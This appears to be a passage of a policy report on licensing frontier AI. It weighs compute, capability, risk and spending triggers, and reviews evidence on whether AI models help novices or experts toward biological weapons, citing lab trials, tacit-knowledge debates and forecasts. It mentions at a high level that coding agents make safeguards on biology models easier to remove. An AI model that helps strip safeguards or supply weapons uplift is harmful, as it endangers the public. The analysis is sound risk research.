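Engineers estimate the chance of core damage by working through the ways an accident could unfold. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 25 years, all its backup generators fail on one such occasion in 1,000, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The chance of core damage from this sequence is 0.04 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000004, or four in a million per year. Engineers add up the results for all the sequences they can think of. Many of the figures come from long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail.

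Even with this much data, the estimates are open to dispute. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered major core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American benchmark. This rate mixes old and new designs, and one tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns, so it isn't a fair estimate for a modern plant. But it suggests that engineers can leave an important cause out of their estimates.

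AI has no comparable record, and developers replace models before much evidence about any one of them builds up. Misuse is also harder to model than mechanical failure, because attackers look for ways around safeguards.

Companies therefore tend to describe the risk in words. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable Anthropic models was "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it, though METR did not claim that the risk was high. A regulator applying a numerical limit would need far more precision than either organization offered.

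Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they are based directly on how much harm is acceptable, but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies first decide on an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level, since a private company has little authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

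Suppose, for example, that the limit is one additional mass-casualty attack per 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year, and that 20 groups a year would use a model to attempt one. The model could then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The regulator would look for tests that show when a model gives that much help.

The answer is unreliable because nobody knows how many such groups there are. If there were 200 instead of 20, the permitted increase would be ten times smaller. The calculation is still useful because critics can see the assumption and dispute it. When a company says only that a model does not provide "significant" help, its assumption about how many people might misuse the model stays hidden.

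### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating the company rather than each model. This approach, called entity-based regulation, covers a developer because of characteristics such as its spending. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

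A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods and is easier for lawmakers to follow. Under a spending threshold, the regulator would not have to decide whether to count the operations used in a failed training run, or how much fine-tuning turns an old model into a new one. A company could report on dangerous abilities in any of its systems at regular intervals and before any major decision that might substantially increase the risk.

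Regulating the company also covers dangers that no single model creates. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method or overlook an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine several smaller models to do something that none could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where bad management can suddenly make a safe product risky. They contrast this with drugs, which usually do not become more dangerous after they are shipped.

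A company might try to avoid a threshold based on the developer by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

The more serious objection is that a small company can make a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the largest developers would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They write that strict controls on possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Open-weight models make this problem more urgent.

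An entity trigger identifies which companies need supervision, but not which of their models are too dangerous to release, which is what a deployment licence is meant to settle. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the regulated companies should have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's.

### Specialised biology models

Biological AI tools, which are trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, are among the models that fit these thresholds worst. Most pose little risk and help scientists develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but a few could help experts design pathogens worse than any known today.

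Biological models can be very cheap to build. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 at predicting the structure of molecules. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, an earlier version, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. Its training data, a public archive of protein structures, took decades and about $12 billion to collect. Data may therefore limit dangerous biological models much more than compute does, although they are unsure how far this holds for every kind of tool.

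Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* found in 2024 that only three publicly known models seemed to exceed the special compute threshold for biology in the US executive order then in force. This adds to Heim and Koessler's doubts about such a threshold.

Capability tests can be dangerous to run on biological tools. A tester who asks a chatbot about weapons is usually checking whether it will reveal something experts already know, but testing a biological tool properly might mean using it to design a new virus and then making the virus to see whether the design works. Halstead considers this too dangerous and too expensive. He suggests that governments instead list worrying abilities and search published research for signs that existing tools have them. This is much safer, but governments can find a dangerous tool this way only after somebody has described it in print,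 and by then the developers have often published the tool as well.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to evaluate such models for safety before release, but according to Righetti and colleagues, developers have done so for fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases. The models come from many universities and companies in different countries, and most are openly available. Some have safeguards, but Righetti and colleagues found that coding agents are making these easier to remove.

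### Four triggers applied to three models

This example uses three hypothetical models and the same invented assumptions as before, that 20 groups a year would attempt an attack and that the acceptable limit is one additional attack per 1,000 years.

A leading laboratory, which spends $10 billion a year on research, trains a new general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Without safeguards, the model would raise the chance of success for each of the 20 groups by one in 2,000. The laboratory offers a safeguarded version to the public and a less restricted one to vetted organisations. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which are the same underlying model according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In this example, the laboratory's safeguards and vetting stop 19 of the 20 groups.

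A start-up with a research budget of $30 million distils a smaller general-purpose model from a stronger one, using 1.8 × 10^24 operations, and publishes the weights. This model is slightly weaker and raises each group's chance of success by one in 2,500, but anyone can remove its safeguards, so all 20 groups can use it.

A university team spends $200,000 on a biology model that takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations to train, and publishes the weights. Only two of the groups have the expertise to use it. Nobody knows how much it would help them, and estimates of the increase in their chance of success range from one in 100,000 to one in 200.

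| Trigger for a licence | Laboratory's model | Distilled open-weight model | Biology model | Where the trigger errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: more than 10^25 operations | Licence needed | No licence | No licence | Ignores what the student model learned from its teacher, and what specialised data can do |
| Capability: raises a group's chance of success by more than one in 20,000 | Licence needed | Licence needed, if somebody tests it before release | Unclear | Ignores safeguards and depends on good tests |
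| Risk: more than one additional attack per 1,000 years | No licence, if the safeguards work as assumed | Licence needed | Unclear | Depends on figures that nobody can measure well |
| Entity: more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | Licence needed | No licence | No licence | Ignores the model itself |

Each figure in the risk row is the number of groups that can use the model multiplied by the help it gives them. For the laboratory's model this is 1 × 1/2,000, or one additional attack per 2,000 years, which is half the limit. If the safeguards stopped only 16 of the 20 groups, the risk would be 4 × 1/2,000, or one per 500 years, and the model would need a licence. The distilled model's risk is 20 × 1/2,500, or one per 125 years, which is eight times the limit. The biology model's risk could be anywhere from a fiftieth of the limit to ten times the limit.

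The two triggers easiest to apply, compute and spending, cover only the laboratory's model, which on these figures is much less dangerous than the distilled one. A compute threshold of 10^26 would miss all three models. The capability trigger works better, but a regulator can use it only if it already knows which models to test, and it may not hear of the start-up until the weights are public. The spending trigger would not cover the biology model even if a large drug company had made it, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition includes only research aimed at general-purpose AI.

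A combination would work better than any one trigger. The regulator could use spending alongside compute to choose which models to test, then use an estimate of the remaining risk to help judge whether the safeguards are good enough. To reach small developers of general-purpose models, the law could also require anyone planning to publish weights to run a few quick, inexpensive tests first. Those tests cannot show that a strong model is dangerous, but with good elicitation they can rule out danger from many weak ones. This requirement would add some cost for thousands of harmless projects and would not reach developers abroad.

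The fourth premise therefore holds for the general-purpose models of large developers, as long as the regulator can accept considerable expert judgment instead of a clear threshold. It is much weaker for cheap open-weight models, which a regulator could classify but might not find in time. For specialised biology models, nobody has yet proposed a threshold that reliably separates the few dangerous ones from the rest.

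## The objection that expertise decides what harm is possible

The fifth premise is that control over models would substantially limit the harm. Several specialists in biological weapons doubt this, because they think an attack depends much more on the attacker than on the attacker's software. Their objection has four steps:

1. An attack that kills a large number of people takes practical skill, materials and organisation as well as information.
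2. An AI model supplies mainly information.
3. People who lack the other things will fail even with the model, and people who have them can usually get the information elsewhere.
4. A licence that depends on what a model can do therefore targets the wrong thing.

The objection is much weaker for cyberattacks because they need no special materials and the model can do the skilled work itself. GLM-5.3, for example, did the job of an experienced hacker when it worked out how to attack Firefox from software patches.

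The first step is well supported in biology. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, the skill needed to handle dangerous organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining them, because living things change and react unpredictably to their surroundings. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described information as only one part of a chain that ends with a physical release. It also found that the chatbots of the time added little to what a planner could get from the internet, but those models were much weaker than today's.

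### Tacit knowledge and the plant at Stepnogorsk

The fullest version of the objection comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University and has interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she notes that since the 1980s people have predicted that one new technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons. She thinks these predictions confuse having instructions with being able to follow them.

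What the instructions leave out is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice or that a team holds, and that no document fully captures. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes three kinds:

- **Personal knowledge** is the skill that one scientist builds up over years. Some of it is unconscious, so the scientist may not know which habits make an experiment work. Other people can learn it only by working alongside that scientist for a long time.
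- **Team knowledge**, which she calls communal, develops when people work together on a project. No member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up.
- **Organisational knowledge** lies in an institution's habits, its ways of reasoning and the way it divides up the work. A badly run organisation can stop capable people from learning from one another.

No single person can have all three, and in her view a weapons programme needs them all.

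Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it, then sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not make the weapon from the documents. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to their own equipment, skills and local conditions. The effort took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a separate study of a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, also concluded that such a weapon takes more than money, recipes and equipment.

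Even eminent scientists had to learn bioweapons work. In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute that recruited leading smallpox researchers in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. Veterans of the American programme told her that it had taken about two decades to reach that point.

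These cases come from armies, which wanted large stocks of reliable weapons. A terrorist group might settle for much less, especially if it used a contagious disease, so it would probably need less time than the Soviet programme did. But it would have to work in secret. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy makes it harder for people to share what they know, and that this hampered small programmes as well as large ones.

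She concludes that governments should focus on making it harder to acquire expertise and to combine the parts of a weapons programme, rather than respond to a new technology first by regulating it. She does not oppose licences in general, and she wants more countries to have effective export controls because a covert programme that must buy from many suppliers may end up with equipment that does not fit together. She objects that AI rules start from worst cases, when officials could first observe what scientists manage to do with the tools.

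### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest biological weapons programme of any known non-state group, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on its weapons and put a scientist with doctoral training in virology in charge of the biological work. In the early 1990s it repeatedly released what it hoped were deadly agents, apparently without harming anyone. It had more success with the nerve gas sarin, which killed 20 people in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

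Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed members of the cult. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. The cult's chief biologist was an expert in viruses but was trying to work with bacteria. Organisational problems also hindered the work. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please the leader, and the cult shelved its work several times for fear of the police.

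Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved one problem with its biological programme, others would still have stopped it, which supports the objection. But he also thinks that bungling did as much harm to the programme as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be less inept. A knowledgeable adviser could have pointed out some of the mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) reports that ChatGPT could already explain a basic point that, on one theory, the cult's chief biologist had failed to grasp.

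Later groups did little better with unconventional weapons. Peter Bergen points out in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, that Islamic State made only crude chemical weapons, even though it had some 30,000 fighters and at one point taxed more people than live in New York City. He also notes that the 2016 shooting at a nightclub in Orlando killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters of 2001, although the gunman had no training from any terrorist group.

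The comparison suggests that biological attacks are rare partly because most people who want to kill have easier ways to do it, so few have tried biology. History is therefore good evidence of how hard the work was for those who tried, but much weaker evidence of how many people would try if a model made it look easier.

### Novices and experts

People who say that expertise is what matters may mean that novices will stay harmless because they lack it, or that AI is most dangerous in the hands of people who already have it. Either claim can be true without the other. A model might be useless to novices and add nothing to what experts already know, or it might help both groups.

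Sandbrink thinks chatbots mainly lower the barriers for people with less skill, because they make existing knowledge easier to use, while biological design tools mainly raise the limit of what skilled people can do. He expects the two to converge as chatbots become able to operate the design tools.

The right rule depends on which claims are true:

| | AI adds little for experts | AI makes experts much more dangerous |
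|---|---|---|
| **Novices stay harmless** | A model licence would achieve little | Control who can use specialised tools and unrestricted models |
| **AI lets novices succeed** | Control the models that the general public can use | Do both |

If the danger comes from novices, a regulator should worry most about models that millions of people can use, especially open-weight models. In that case, a company could reasonably give the public a safeguarded version and let vetted laboratories use an unrestricted one. This arrangement is much less reassuring if the danger comes from experts, because they work in the vetted laboratories. The anthrax letters raised the same problem for laboratory licences.

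A test of whether a model helps beginners can easily miss the help it gives specialists. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes trials with people who have minimal technical training, to measure whether the model instructs them as well as a teacher with a doctorate would. A model could fall short of that standard and still save a specialist months of work. Anthropic's lower and higher thresholds for biological weapons separate the two cases. Another company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), combines them in a single definition, which covers a model that helps a person with only introductory biology develop a weapon or one that helps design much more damaging weapons.

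*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers should specify which attacker they have in mind before they test a model. It proposes describing the attacker by technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A licensing agency would need a similar description, because an applicant's claim that "this model provides no significant help" means little unless the applicant specifies whom it would not help.

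Many attackers would fall somewhere between beginners and specialists. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university. More than half of those had scientific or technical degrees, most often in engineering. Someone trained in a neighbouring field, like Aum's virologist, might gain more from a model than a beginner or a specialist would, because they could judge much of its advice and would still have a lot to learn from it.

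A distinguished career in civilian biology does not make somebody an immediate danger if leading smallpox researchers took five years to learn weapons work. Restricting the tools that experts use would also be difficult. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries.

In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, Jaime Yassif and two co-authors argue that denying terrorists the materials and expertise they need is feasible, but that denying them to many states is perhaps impossible. Licensing AI models would do little to stop a government that can hire its own scientists.

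### A chain of five steps

The third step of the objection assumes that help with one part of an attack makes little difference while the other parts remain hard. Simple arithmetic with invented figures shows what is wrong with this assumption. Suppose a small group of novices must succeed at all five independent parts of an attack, and a model helps only with the first.

| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
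|---|---|---|
| Information and planning | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Practical skill | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Materials | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Organisation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Carrying out the attack | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All five | 0.00024 | 0.00096 |

Without the model, the group's chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00024, or about one in 4,200. With the model, it is four times as high but still below one in 1,000. The lack of skill keeps both chances low without reducing the proportional increase. If the chance at the second step were 0.01 instead of 0.1, both overall chances would be a tenth as large, and the second would still be four times the first.

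Whether an increase from 0.00024 to 0.00096 matters depends on how many groups try. The previous section's invented assumptions were 20 groups a year and a limit of one additional attack per 1,000 years. Under those assumptions, the model adds 20 × 0.00072 = 0.0144 attacks a year, or about one every 70 years, which is 14 times the limit. If only one group tries every ten years, the model adds one attack in about 14,000 years, and the regulator could reasonably ignore the increase. Critics who expect very few attempts can therefore accept the arithmetic and still oppose a licence.

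The example also supports part of the objection. Perfect information could raise the total at most fivefold, because the probability of the first step cannot exceed 1, while perfect practical skill would raise it tenfold. A tool that supplied skill would therefore be more dangerous to release than one that supplied only facts.

Suppose an expert faces the same last three steps but has a 0.8 chance of success at the first step and 0.7 at the second. The expert's overall chance is 0.00672, or about one in 150. If a model raises the first figure from 0.8 to 0.9, the overall chance rises by only an eighth, but that increase of 0.00084 is slightly more than the model added for the novices. A little help for one expert can therefore add as much risk as a lot of help for one group of novices. Novices may still account for most of the added risk if many more of them try.

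### When the steps affect one another

Multiplying the five chances is correct only if success at one step does not change the chances at the others, but in practice it often would.

Knowledge can make other steps easier. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, answers critics who say that materials and equipment are the "true" bottleneck. It argues that additional dangerous knowledge still increases the expected harm when other obstacles remain, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around those obstacles. Suppose the model in the example also raises the novices' practical skill from 0.1 to 0.3 and their organisation from 0.2 to 0.4. Their overall chance is then 0.00576, which is 24 times the original figure instead of four times.

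Ability also tends to cluster. If one group in ten always passes two steps and the other nine always fail both, each step has an average success rate of 0.1. Multiplying those rates gives 0.01, yet a tenth of all groups pass both steps. Multiplying average success rates can therefore make competent attackers look much rarer than they are.

Sandbrink points out that more people might also attempt the work if AI made it seem achievable, which would raise the risk even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. A group that fails can try again, as Aum did for years, although each attempt gives the police another chance to notice.

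Some of these connections support the objection. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that the stages of a weapons programme have to fit together, and that material that looked promising early on sometimes failed later, even in the American and Soviet programmes. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her podcast interview, new tools, including AI, also require new expertise to solve the problems they create. If the model raised the chance of success at the first step to 0.8 but its unfamiliar suggestions halved the chance at the second, the overall chance would only double.

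### Whether a model can supply the missing skill

The most direct replies to the objection attack its second step, that a model supplies mainly information.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They want to break it down into separate abilities and ask which ones a model could explain in words. By their definition, as *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarizes it, knowledge that somebody can express in words is no longer tacit. Brent and McKelvey talked with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a virus in the laboratory.

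Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, who set off a bomb in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he taught himself from material on the internet and solved unexpected problems. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require.

Breivik's case shows that a determined person can learn a dangerous skill alone. But he was working with chemicals, and Aum's record suggests that chemistry is easier than biology to learn from a recipe. He also killed far more people with guns that day than with the bomb. The conversations with the models show what the models could explain, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that verbal explanation is not enough. She would add that a novice cannot tell when the model is wrong.

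Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply on behalf of scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They accept that some tacit knowledge takes years to acquire, but deny that an attacker needs all of it. They rank skills by how long a beginner would take to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Following a written procedure correctly and recognising common mistakes each take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions or diagnosing a failure that nobody has described before can take years. They say that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and that very many people have these. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

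Their ranking improves on treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. Whether it defeats the objection depends on their claim about the simplest route, which outsiders cannot easily check because publishing the evidence could help an attacker. Students also learn with teachers, working equipment and no need to hide. The two sides disagree partly because the article deals with producing a pathogen, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument covers everything from the first experiment to the finished weapon.

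Another reply is that a model may itself provide access to expertise. The staff at Stepnogorsk had protocols but nobody to ask until the designers arrived. Someone using a model can describe what went wrong, share a photograph and get suggestions for what to try next. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models often matched or beat experts on computer-based tasks, though these involved no laboratory work.

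Sandbrink expects this kind of help to convey only some tacit knowledge. A model could pass on tips that experts know but rarely write down, and it could partly replace a team by combining knowledge from several fields. It could help little with muscle memory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably dispute the point about teams, since she thinks a team creates knowledge by working together that its members could not simply have pooled beforehand.

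At Stepnogorsk, a perfect AI adviser might have replaced the visiting scientists' explanations and saved up to two years. The plant would still have needed experiments to adapt the process, and those took three years with the experts' help. It might also have shortened that period by suggesting more useful experiments, but somebody would still have had to carry them out.

Robots could eventually do some of that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment, but stresses that the effect on real-world risk remains uncertain. Olvera reports in *Tacit Knowledge* that companies have automated particular procedures, but that experts must recalibrate the machines for each new one. For now, this limits automation mostly to people who are experts or can hire them.

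The second step of the objection fairly described the chatbots of 2023, but it is becoming less accurate as models get better at diagnosing problems. A beginner's failure with an older model may be weak evidence about a newer one. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that some failures in a 2025 trial came from the models' bad advice as well as from any lack of practical skill. Better models can give better advice long before they can replace practice at the bench.

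## What experiments show about AI and missing expertise

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had. Measuring it requires a comparison group, because a beginner who succeeds with a chatbot might also have succeeded with a search engine. Low uplift would support the objection about expertise, since withholding a model would achieve little. Researchers have measured uplift in a biology laboratory, on computer-based biology problems and in hacking exercises, with very different results.

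### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

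Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

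Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

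Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks proved much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring small volumes of liquid and genetic material. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it still makes a very large effect unlikely. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, draws the same conclusion.

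AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner.

In the cell task, more than half of the beginners in the internet group succeeded without a teacher or AI, even though keeping cells alive depends on clean technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye, skills that biologists usually learn from a mentor. This result counts against the view that tacit knowledge is a very high barrier.

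The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, link the tasks into one process or hide what they were doing. It was harder in that they could not study at home or ask anyone for help. In the AI group, 40 per cent never showed a model a photograph of their work, but the people who used AI most did no better in the cell task than those who used it least.

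### Bad advice and missing skill

The original analysis seemed to show that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle in the DNA task. It counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 of them completed the task. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked those figures against the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks.

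Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and four of those people chose the wrong way to join the pieces. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate at the practical step was therefore as high as 41 per cent, not the 21 per cent the original count implied.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Virus production also had a low success rate, so better advice on DNA would not have removed every obstacle.

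The models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice about which pieces to choose, especially in response to poorly written questions. Choosing the pieces required no manual skill, so a model should have been good at it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most important mistakes, and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but their comparison tested the models' advice, not what beginners could do with it.

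A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), also suggests that AI may help beginners with practical work. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time.

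After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the other group, but the attempts it describes include only two successes. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the study is weak evidence of what beginners could do alone. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which the researchers tried during preparation, gave bad advice, repeatedly telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

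### Why beginners do better on a screen

Beginners gained much more from AI in a study that used models from the same period but involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and most did a single coding task.

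People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The study had some flaws, such as a few participants finding some of the questions online, but these seem too small to explain a fourfold difference.

There are several likely reasons why the two studies disagree:

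- **The model could do the whole task on a screen.** Models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them, so many participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. In a laboratory, somebody still has to carry out the advice.
- **The questions were already well written.** Experts had supplied the technical terms and relevant facts. A beginner in a laboratory first has to notice a problem and describe it accurately. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it could show them what to do.
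- **The laboratory trial gave no credit for partial success in its main result.** Someone who gets each step of a 20-step procedure right 90 per cent of the time will complete the whole procedure in only about 12 per cent of attempts.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. That is probably true, but according to the reanalysis, one of the main failures in the laboratory trial was a digital task that the models got wrong.

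The table roughly combines the two studies, using the earlier invented example of a group that must succeed at five steps. In that example, the model quadrupled the chance of success at the information step, which is close to the 4.16 in the on-screen study. The table also multiplies the chance of success at the practical step by the estimates from the laboratory trial. The last column again assumes that 20 groups a year make an attempt.

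| Effect of AI on practical success | Chance of completing all five steps | Compared with no AI | Additional attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times, the low estimate | 0.00071 | 3 times | One in about 106 years |
| 1.42 times, the central estimate | 0.00136 | 5.7 times | One in about 45 years |
| 2.62 times, the high estimate | 0.00252 | 10.5 times | One in about 22 years |

These are not forecasts, because the inputs are invented, accuracy on test questions differs from success at planning an attack, and the two studies partly measure the same abilities. But the example shows that a disappointing laboratory result does not necessarily mean the total uplift is small.

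### What forecasters expected

The laboratory result surprised most of the people the Forecasting Research Institute had asked to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of people completing all three tasks | Internet only | With AI |
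|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. Regulators should therefore be cautious about relying only on subject experts to judge what a beginner could do with a model.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused disease outbreak, whether from an accident or an attack, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent among the 65 people who answered again after learning the result. Forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7 per cent when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it.

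The forecasters thought that a fivefold improvement in laboratory success would roughly double the risk of a disaster. This fits the view that other obstacles matter too, though it is only a judgment, and many of the same people had just overestimated the uplift. They expected 7 per cent of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, but they made that forecast before the reanalysis showed how much bad advice had contributed to the failures.

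### Trials with newer models and with experts

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with a 2026 model. One reason is that such trials are slow. In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), one of the researchers who ran the 2025 trial says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial.

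The researcher therefore proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using it to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could release it, then tighten the safeguards if a later trial showed more danger than expected, but this would not work for an open-weight model.

The quicker tests need checking. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test questions are no longer useful for assessing the latest models. Recent improvements were mostly in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

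Some trials have tested planning with newer models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, describes a small trial and concludes that there was no material uplift. Laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

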